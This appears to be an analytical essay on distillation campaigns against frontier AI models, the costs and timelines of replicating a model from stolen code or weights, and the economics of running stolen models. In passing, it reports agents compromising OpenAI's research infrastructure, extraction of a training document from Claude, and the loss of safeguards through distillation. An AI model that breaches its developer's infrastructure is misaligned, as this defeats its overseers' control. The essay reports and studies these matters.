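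Training on another model's outputs takes far less compute than pre-training. Suppose a rival collects 151 million exchanges, Anthropic's count for Alibaba between May and July 2026, with 2,000 tokens of output in each, or about 300 billion tokens in total. At $25 per million tokens, the list price for Claude Opus 4.6, the output would cost about $7.5 million. The prompts would cost extra, and in long agent sessions they could cost more than the output. Training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on all the output would take about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 47,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, and cost less than $100,000. Pre-training that model took about fifty times as much compute.

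### The 2026 campaigns

Accusations of this kind go back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface, as Just Security recounts. Anthropic published the first detailed numbers on 23 February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it reported campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and gave counts for five.

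| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days, June–July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
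| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

The five later counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Not all of them became training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies, but it says only that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges. SenseTime instead bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

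These are one company's figures about its competitors, and Anthropic uses them to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported. It does give some evidence for its attributions. For example, it matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. But the number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much a laboratory's model improved.

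On 8 September 2026 the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a much stronger claim in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy". The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained this way.

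The public version of the advisory does not support the word "core", because it lists models and skills but includes no measurement of how a Chinese model performs with and without the distilled data. Some of its dates are also hard to reconcile. The agencies say that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025 on outputs from models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 did not come out until August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models, but they did not say so.

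Moonshot has given the most specific reply, in a dispute that began in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the company of using Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model, to build its own Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its gains to original architecture (Li, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). He also said that a new training method made 20 trillion tokens as effective as 40 trillion. That would account for some of K3's strength, but it doesn't settle whether Moonshot also trained on Claude's answers.

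Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Moonshot would therefore have had to research, distil, train and release a frontier model in 15 days, which Xia joked would be a Guinness record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). This is a good argument against K3 having been based on Fable. It doesn't rule out a late round of distillation on an otherwise finished model, since 1,000 chips could supply the 47,000 chip-hours calculated above in about two days. Anthropic's September account also gives the accusation limited support, because the only laboratory it names as having tried to distil Fable is Zhipu, which gave up and switched to models with weaker safeguards.

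Independent researchers were also sceptical. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that several pointed to the lack of evidence that K3 was distilled, and some to its technical innovations. According to Li, even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked Moonshot for releasing K3's weights, accepted that distillation could not explain its performance.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February allegations when TechInformed reported them. China's commerce ministry responded to the September advisory the next day. It called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a common practice that U.S. companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The two sides disagree more about whether distillation is theft and how much it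 contributes than about whether companies distil one another's models.

### What a student learns from its teacher

Distillation works well for teaching reasoning to a model that already has the relevant knowledge. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it compared two ways of improving the same open 32-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning alone brought the model to 47% on a hard mathematics competition. Training on about 800,000 examples produced with R1 brought it to 72.6%, not far behind R1's 79.8%. So a rival with a modest budget may do better by training on the original model's answers than by running the developer's reinforcement learning code.

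Distillation can work with few examples. In *s1*, another 2025 experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model of the same size on 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Google model. Its score on the same competition rose from 27% to 50% after 26 minutes of training on 16 chips. A thousand examples are too few to teach much mathematics, so they more likely taught the model to work through problems at length, using knowledge from pre-training. A fork with only the code would have to pay for its own pre-training before distillation could have a similar effect, unless it used another developer's public weights.

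*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) tested whether a student model learns less from a teacher far above its level, as some researchers have suspected. It used two teachers from Google's Gemma 2 family on five tasks where the gap between models was large. Distillation helped on all five. Students of the larger teacher did as well or better on four, and the smaller teacher was better for small students on only one. A rival therefore has little reason to choose a weaker teacher, though the tasks were short puzzles and the larger teacher had only 27 billion parameters.

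Long tasks are harder to copy. A student that imitates an expert's transcripts sees only the situations the expert got into. Once it makes a mistake of its own, it faces a situation the examples don't cover, and it may make further mistakes. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares ways around this problem. In the full method, the student could consult a stronger adviser during training and then learned from scores on its own attempts. It succeeded on 59.8% of long tasks without the adviser's help. A version that only imitated the responses from the consultations reached 55.4%, and one with no distillation step reached 47.5%. Imitation captured much of the gain, but to get the rest, a rival would have to run its student through practice environments, which are one of the inputs it was trying to avoid needing.

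It is less clear how far the gains spread beyond the copied tasks. An influential 2023 study by Gudibande and colleagues found that student models picked up a teacher model's confident style but improved little on tasks the examples did not cover. Anthropic now reports that reasoning learned from a frontier model carries over to other tasks, and can help a student with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the harvested exchanges barely mention them. The difference may be due to stronger students and examples that include reasoning, but Anthropic has not published the details needed to check.

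Anthropic says that a model's safeguards against misuse do not transfer to a model distilled from it. Undesirable behaviours may transfer, and *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) warns that more efficient distillation could speed this up.

A rival could also skip training and put a stronger model's skill into written instructions. In *D-Skill* (2026), an AI analyst compares how a stronger "teacher" model and a weaker "student" model attempt the same task, then turns the differences into a page of instructions for the student. This closed 75% to 95% of the performance gap on spreadsheet tasks, simulated household tasks and chess puzzles. The method worked much less well when the student did the analysis, and it can pass on only abilities that fit into instructions the student can follow.

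None of these methods works on a model the rival cannot query. Anthropic had seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. If the near-complete AGI is still unreleased, a rival with its code could distil only the developer's older products or another company's models. To bring the resulting model up to the original's level, the rival would need the code's reinforcement learning methods and environments to run them in.

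### Skill that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have not written down, and often could not write down in full. It differs from the algorithmic insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want to protect, many of which they describe as compact and easy to pass on. An employee might give away such an insight in a casual conversation, but nobody can pass on several years' experience of large training runs that way.

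Meta's engineers kept an unusually frank record of what that experience involves while training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Meta released the model and the engineers' logbook in 2022. The engineers estimated that the run needed about 33 days of uninterrupted computing on 992 Nvidia A100 chips, but it took about two months. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers swapped out more than 100 machines.

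Hardware was a simpler problem than finding training settings that worked. In an earlier series of attempts, the engineers used their own settings, and after repeated failures they moved closer to those other laboratories had published. During the final run, the loss sometimes shot up without warning, which can ruin a model if training continues. When this happened, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate (how far each correction moves the weights) and tried again. They chose the checkpoint by looking at other measurements for signs that the trouble had already begun. At one point they changed the method that turns errors into corrections, saw progress stall, and changed it back.

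Any copy of the code would include the starting settings, but it would include the decisions to intervene during training only if someone had recorded them. A rival that restarted too late would waste days of computing, and one that cut the learning rate too readily would end up with a worse model.

The general argument comes from *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), in which the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew on interviews with American nuclear weapons designers. The laboratories had documents, drawings and elaborate simulation programs, but the programs were approximations, and designers needed years of work beside experienced colleagues to learn when to trust them. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if only the designers held this judgement, it could be lost when they retired, and a later generation would have to reinvent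 part of the technology.

They also looked at countries that had copied the bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium design in 1945, but the Soviets did not test a bomb until August 1949. Britain, which had sent scientists to work at Los Alamos, decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952. Los Alamos had needed a little over two years to develop the first bomb. These delays are weaker evidence of the need for unwritten know-how than they seem, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium. For a rival AI developer, getting chips would cause the equivalent delay.

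Other evidence suggests that newcomers can make progress without unwritten know-how. Between 1964 and 1967, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, had three young physicists with no weapons experience try to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. However, experienced staff told them how their proposed tests would have turned out, and they never had to build the device.

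### Where a rival could get the missing skill

Code preserves more know-how than a blueprint does, because machinists have to interpret a drawing, whereas a training program does the same thing for anyone who runs it on suitable hardware. Developers have also automated much of what the OPT engineers did by hand. Meta reported in 2024 that 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three needed significant manual work. DeepSeek said it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint while training V3. A codebase copied in 2026 would probably include years of such fixes.

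If the rival got logs like Meta's, it would learn more, because the logs record failed attempts and the reasons for each change. An engineer's notes or a folder of incident reports could help an inexperienced team more than another few thousand lines of code.

A rival could also hire people who have done the work before, though this is expensive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers pay for ideas and reputation as well as practical skill, so they don't show how much unwritten know-how is worth on its own. But a few experienced hires might be enough to help a less experienced team use a stolen codebase, even if they brought no files with them.

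AI assistants may now supply some of the missing know-how. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs, work close to what Meta's engineers did around the clock in 2021. Alibaba used Claude to help develop its model-building infrastructure and reinforcement learning environments. A rival could give an assistant the entire stolen repository and ask why the developer chose a setting or what to check when the loss rises. How much Claude contributed to those companies' results is unknown, but a team can now get help from an assistant that it would once have had to hire people to provide.

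These sources help most with problems that somebody has already solved. If nobody has yet trained the model, the original team would have the system's designers to help diagnose new problems, while a rival would have to diagnose them without that help.

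## How long a copy takes to catch up

The time a rival with only the code needs to produce a working copy depends on how long each step takes and which steps must wait for others. The rival can hire engineers while it gathers data, but it needs chips before it can start the main training run and a base model before it can start post-training. The estimates here assume that the copied recipe works and that the training run is the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

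### Stage by stage

A rival that already runs a suitable cluster needs no time to get chips, but others could need more than a year. In 2024, xAI, then a newcomer, filled a disused factory in Memphis with 100,000 H100s in 122 days, but most builders are slower. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, construction began in June 2024 and the first racks of new chips arrived about a year later. Renting avoids the building work, but a newcomer may have to queue. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for model output seems to be growing much faster than supply.

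Adapting the code to the kind of chip it was written for should take a few weeks. In Memphis, xAI began training 19 days after the first rack arrived, though it was using its own software. Adapting the code to a different chip could take months and might fail. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

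Meanwhile, other staff can rebuild the data. Ben Cottier, who studied how the methods behind OpenAI's GPT-3 spread, estimated in 2022 that a lack of ready-made data delayed the volunteer research group EleutherAI by about four weeks, with a plausible range of one to ten weeks. Expert examples and practice environments take longer to make, but the rival doesn't need them until post-training, so it can make them during the main training run.

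The rival would next run small tests. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B covers about 11 weeks. The final run took about two months of that, so the failed starts took roughly three weeks. A team about to spend $700 million on one run might reasonably test for longer.

Epoch AI has the best data on the length of the main run. In its sample of 38 large language models, training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch calculates that runs longer than about nine months (with an uncertainty range of 6 to 14) don't make economic sense, because a developer would gain more by waiting for better chips and methods. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 in under two months on only 2,048 chips, but its run was more than a hundred times smaller than Grok 4's.

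Post-training can be quick. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that the reinforcement learning for R1 took about 80 hours on 512 chips, after about 198 hours for an experimental version. Those figures exclude the time DeepSeek's staff spent preparing tasks and fixing graders, and developers now use far more computation for this stage. Two months is a reasonable but rough allowance for post-training.

How long evaluation takes depends on how careful the rival is. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of alignment work and safety testing. A rival that only wants to know whether its copy works could be much faster. British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) within about eleven days of Kimi K3's release.

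The table applies these ranges to a rival with 100,000 H100s ready and to one that must first build a cluster of that size.

| Stage | Plausible range | Cluster ready | No cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get chips | None to a year or more | None | Months 0–12 |
| Adapt the code | 3 weeks to several months | Month 0–1 | During the wait |
| Rebuild pre-training data | 1 to 10 weeks | Months 0–2 | During the wait |
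| Run small tests | 3 weeks to 2 months | Months 1–2 | Months 12–13 |
| Main run | 2 to 9 months | Months 2–7 | Months 13–18 |
| Post-train | 2 weeks to several months | Months 7–9 | Months 18–20 |
| Evaluate | 1 week to several months | Months 9–10 | Months 20–21 |

So a rival with a cluster could have a working copy in about ten months, and one without would need closer to two years. Tripling the chips would cut the main run to seven weeks and let the rival with a cluster finish in under seven months. It would do little to shorten the other five months, which are mostly work done by people.

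The second total could also be shorter. Building as fast as xAI did would reduce it to about 13 months. If new methods tripled efficiency each year, as assumed earlier, a slower builder that kept up with them could finish the main run in under two months and the whole project in about 18 months. Epoch thinks developers can add chips partway through a run with some engineering effort, so the rival might not have to wait for the last delivery before starting.

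### What earlier imitators managed

Outsiders have caught up with a leading language model several times, all when the models were much smaller. None of the imitators had stolen code.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model, citing the risk of misuse. It published a paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code to run it, but neither the training code nor the data. In August, six months after the announcement, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a replica of the same size, using about $50,000 worth of donated cloud computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had tried the same thing a few months earlier. He followed the published description as closely as he could, but his model performed worse than the original, and he never found out why.

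GPT-3 took longer to copy. OpenAI's May 2020 paper gave the model's design and many of its settings, and selected users could soon send the model prompts, but OpenAI did not release the training code or the weights. According to Cottier's report for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the paper. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 itself was Meta's OPT-175B, after 23 months. Cottier estimates that Meta's final training run cost $1.7 million, against $12 million for OpenAI's, and that the whole project used about $6 million of compute, against $49 million. Much of the saving came from newer chips. EleutherAI also tried to match GPT-3, but by early 2022 its largest model had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

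The most recent case was the fastest. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It published test scores and showed that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but it did not explain the method and hid the model's full reasoning. DeepSeek released its own preview ten weeks later. In January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI's preview, it released R1, which performed about as well as the finished o1. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's training at $294,000, on top of the $5.6 million for the final run of V3, the base model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling o1 at thirty times lower cost. The four-month gap somewhat understates how long it takes to catch up, because DeepSeek was already building V3.

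Working code would have made most of these projects faster. Leahy could have compared his program with the original and probably found his mistake. Cottier estimated that open training code for GPT-3 would have saved EleutherAI about two months (range one to six months), but Meta only about two weeks (range one to six weeks). Experienced teams can write most of the code themselves. The main obstacle for DeepMind and Google had been not knowing how useful such a model would be, and OpenAI removed it by publishing its results.

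Stolen code probably helps a rival more now than those estimates suggest, because leading developers publish much less about their methods than OpenAI did in 2020. But the ten-month estimate already assumes that the rival skips the search for a training recipe, so the theft is no reason to shorten it again.

### How far behind the open models are

Companies that release their models' weights, many of them Chinese, show how closely a well-funded follower can keep up without a copy of the leader's code. Researchers measure the lag as the time between the release of an open-weight model and the release of the first closed model that scored as high on the same tests.

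In the most recent general estimate, from May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into a single score. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and 7 points.

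Four months may be too low. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. The four-month and seven-month figures can differ because closed models improve in jumps. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6. That is between GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5 in November, which would put Kimi five to eight months behind. The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used its own tests in five subject areas and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

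Newer measurements cover narrower skills. In October 2026 Epoch AI placed the leading open-weight model in cyber tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. A month earlier it found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months. The Decoder reported that the lag had been six to ten months at the start of 2025.

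Whether a model appears to have caught up can depend on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. But in the joint British and American assessment, K3 fell well short of the leading models at cyber tasks.

None of these figures measures the full distance to the leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) points out that the method shows when a closed model reached the same level, not how much better the best closed model is now. In that analysis, the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, yet scored 51 on an index where Claude Fable 5 scored 60. The comparison also covers only released models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), stresses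 that AI companies keep more powerful models for internal use.

If the best open-weight developers reach a released model's level in four to eight months anyway, they would gain little by pausing their own work for ten months to reproduce it from a stolen recipe. They would do better to use the best stolen techniques in their next planned training run. The full recipe would be more useful if the original model was still months from release, because they would have no public results to follow and no outputs to distil.

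### A moving target

The original developer keeps working while the fork trains. If the best models improve by g points a year and the fork needs T years to reach the level the original had when the rival copied it, the fork finishes about g × T points behind. At 14 ECI points a year, a fork that takes ten months would be about 12 points behind, one and a half times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. One that takes 21 months would be about 25 points behind. Advocates of open AGI projects use a similar argument when they predict that a shared network would stay ahead of its forks.

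This delay protects the original developer from a rival that has to match it to succeed. Customers who want the best programming assistant have little reason to pay for one that is ten months out of date, unless it is much cheaper. The delay can also protect against a cyberattack if the defenders have a newer model than the attacker and have already used it to find and fix flaws in their systems.

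A lead gives much less protection when a fixed level of ability is enough. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model was half a year behind the best closed models in cyber skills, but it turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker with such a model only has to act before users get the update.

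Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, observes that small teams often reproduce the results of large organisations soon afterwards with far fewer resources. If unsafe AGI is much easier to build than safe AGI, she argues, a very large number of people might be able to build an unsafe one before anyone has built a safe one. She also considers a case in which the safe system comes first but is too weak to defend against the unsafe ones that soon follow, so that being ahead would not help the leader much.

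The past replications support her claim about timing better than her claim about resources. OPT-175B was cheap largely because chips had improved, and a Grok 4-sized run still costs far more than a small team can afford. But if costs fell by two-thirds each year, the $700 million run would cost under $80 million in two years, which is within MiniMax's former research budget. Defenders would still have had those two years to prepare, which is plenty of time to patch a browser but possibly not enough to build defences against an engineered disease.

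A fork could also catch up while the leader pauses. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A rival indifferent to safety might not have stopped. Two weeks is short compared with ten months, but a developer close to AGI might have good reason to pause for longer.

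### When agents do the research

The pace of 14 points a year may already be out of date because AI now does part of the research. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how its staff use agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

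There is also evidence that this work makes the models improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. After examining the company's internal data for 11 weeks, METR's evaluators tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

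The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, so it does not establish that the company with the best AI will pull away from everyone else. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. METR could not publish most of its best evidence because Anthropic removed it to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that Anthropic thinks its methods would work elsewhere.

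The leaders do have two advantages that a fork's owner cannot easily buy. They can use their strongest models before anyone else, and they have more chips for testing ideas. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's staff sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to humans, but said that its coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key pre-training insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. If that continues, each new internal model will help its owner build the next one. In September OpenAI named compute as another limit on progress, one that may matter more as agents remove other delays.

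Agents could also supply some of the experience a fork's owner lacks, especially in monitoring a large training run. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed at 75% of complex inference coding tasks. That failure rate would matter less to a fork, because the stolen codebase already contains the difficult inference code. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices. At that rate, a team of 100 would spend $48 million over 200 working days, a small addition to a $700 million run.

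Suppose a rival has a cluster, and agents halve its five months of preparation, post-training and evaluation but cannot shorten the main training run. The fork would then be ready in seven and a half months instead of ten. If the leader improved at 1.9 times the old pace over that time, or about 27 points a year, the fork would finish about 17 points behind instead of 12. With faster research, a rival that needs only the level it copied would get there sooner, but one that wants to match the leader would have more ground to make up.

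## If trained weights are copied too

A rival that copies the finished weights along with the code does not have to pay for a training run. It could load the weights onto its chips, start the developer's inference software, and have a working system within days. A rival that copied only the code and had a cluster ready would need about ten months to reach the same point.

If the original developer is still training the model, the rival gets a checkpoint instead and has to pay for the rest of the run. A checkpoint taken four-fifths of the way through a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP leaves 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $140 million.

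That sum assumes the remaining work is pre-training. But reinforcement learning comes last, and at the 10% utilisation assumed earlier, each operation costs four times as much as in pre-training. Ord (2025) writes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training.

| What the rival copies | FLOP left to pay for | Cost if it is all pre-training | Cost if the second half is reinforcement learning |
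|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 5 × 10^26 | $700 million | $1.8 billion |
| Code and a checkpoint from halfway | 2.5 × 10^26 | $350 million | $1.4 billion |
| Code and a checkpoint from four-fifths | 10^26 | $140 million | $560 million |
| Code and finished weights | None | None | None |

In the last column, a checkpoint from halfway through saves the rival only a fifth of the bill.

A rival in a hurry that copied a late pre-training checkpoint might skip the rest of pre-training and go straight to post-training. Under the scaling exponents that Gundlach and colleagues reported, stopping at four-fifths of the compute leaves the reducible loss only 2% to 3% higher than finishing the run. A real checkpoint would be somewhat worse, because developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run and a good part of the late improvement comes then.

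Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has done something similar lawfully. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, trained it further on text that was mostly code, and then ran reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Cursor says the result was comparable to the best systems at programming. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the final model's training compute came from the Kimi base. Cursor therefore used about three times as much compute as it inherited. It was trying to improve on its starting point, and a rival that only wanted to complete someone else's model could use less.

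Cursor also gave a smaller model three different amounts of further pre-training, then put each version through the same reinforcement learning run. The versions with lower loss went on to earn higher rewards. So a rival that copies a later checkpoint has less training left to pay for and starts reinforcement learning from a better base.

### Weights and methods as loot

Stolen methods let a thief build later systems, whereas stolen weights give it only the one already trained. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the difference with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the preference-based training described earlier. A thief who stole the technique before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have used it to improve every language model it trained afterward.

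The comparison changes if the stolen model can do AI research, because its new owner could also use it to find new methods for building later systems. The owner's chips would limit the pace of this work, since new methods have to be tested on them.

Working backwards from weights to the methods that produced them is much harder. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that Banerjee calls hastily written, argues that stolen weights reveal the model's architecture "but not much else". The architecture includes the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect. The weights don't contain the training text, the settings or a record of the experiments that failed. A commenter on the post added that even the architecture may be hard to recover if the file is a bare list of numbers. A rival that also has the codebase avoids this problem, because the code specifies how to run the weights.

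Researchers have begun to recover some of the missing information. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the data used to fine-tune a model, meaning to train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, came from each source. They didn't have the checkpoints they needed, so they used stand-ins made by blending the weights from before and after fine-tuning in various proportions. At best, their estimates were off by an average of about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for GPT-2, both small models from before 2020. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) used a model's weights to pick substitute training data from a large public collection. In some cases, a model fine-tuned on the substitute data came close to the original's performance.

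Both methods deal with fine-tuning data. Neither would give a rival the reinforcement learning environments or the knowledge needed to keep a large run stable. Banerjee's claim therefore holds up fairly well, though "not much" may become a bit more as these techniques improve.

The main exception is a model whose developer trained it on internal documents, because a thief could ask the model for them. Willison (2025) described how people got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its own character. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had trained Claude on a real document, and said that most of the extracted versions were faithful, though not always completely accurate. The document described how Claude should behave, not how to build it. But the people who extracted it did so without access to the weights, and a thief who had them could make unlimited attempts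 without being monitored.

Developers have a reason to train models on more sensitive material. Holmes and Mann report in *How Microsoft, Meta, xAI Get AI Training Data From Their Employees* that Microsoft's leaders think they can build better coding models from the proprietary code of the company's roughly 100,000 software engineers. An AI laboratory that trained a model on its own training code would get an assistant well suited to working on that code, but the model's weights might then contain parts of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend controlling the use of algorithmic insights as training data at the second of their five security levels and above. A model built to automate its developer's own research is the most likely to have had such training, and it is also the model a rival would most want to steal.

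### What a copy costs to run

Running a model takes only two of the six operations per parameter that training needs:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

where the active parameters are those that a token passes through.

Suppose the stolen model has 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, and uses 200 billion of them for each token. Suppose the rival's chips reach 10% utilisation and an agent writes 50 tokens a second. These figures are assumptions, since the developers of leading closed models rarely publish such details.

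The weights take up 2 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the rival needs at least 25 of them to hold a single copy, and some more for the text the model is working on. Each token takes 4 × 10^11 FLOP. At 10% of its peak speed, a chip produces about 250 tokens a second, so 1,000 chips could serve about 5,000 agents at once, at 50 tokens a second each. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $2,000 an hour, or 40 cents an hour for each agent. The $700 million the training run would have cost could pay for those 1,000 chips for 40 years.

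The number of agents is probably too high, because it is based only on what they write. Agents also have to process what they read, and in long programming sessions they read far more than they write. The estimate is also weak on how efficiently the chips would be used. A chip has to fetch weights from memory each time it produces a token, and it works efficiently only if it can use each fetch for many agents at once. A thief running a handful of agents would get much less out of each chip than a company with millions of customers.

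| Assumed model and utilisation | Fewest chips to hold it | Tokens per second per chip | Agents on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion parameters, 200 billion active, 10% | 25 | 250 | 5,000 |
| The same model at 2% | 25 | 50 | 1,000 |
| A model of Kimi K2.5's size, 10% | 13 | 1,500 | 31,000 |

Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, but only 32 billion are active for each token, so it costs about a sixth as much to run as the illustrative model. A rival could also compress the weights. OpenAI stored most of the weights in its open model gpt-oss-120b at 4.25 bits each, about half a byte, so the whole model fits on one 80-gigabyte chip, according to *GPT-OSS, OpenAI's first open weights models since GPT-2*. With the same compression, the illustrative model would fit on about 14 chips, perhaps with some loss of quality.

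### If the model has to think for a long time

These sums assume that an agent does useful work at an ordinary pace. Reasoning models do better the longer they work on a problem, and Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, has argued that this makes stolen weights less valuable. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he imagines that developers keep training runs the same size and use a hundred times as much computation to run their models. A thief would save the cost of training, which Ord says falls about fourfold a year for a model of a given level. But the thief would still have to pay for inference, which would be most of the total cost at the scale on which companies use leading models.

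With a hundredfold increase, the rival's 1,000 chips in the example above would do the work of 50 agents instead of 5,000. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argues that a terrorist group that stole such a model would struggle to pay for much output, and that if a state stole it, a country with more chips and electricity could still outcompete that state.

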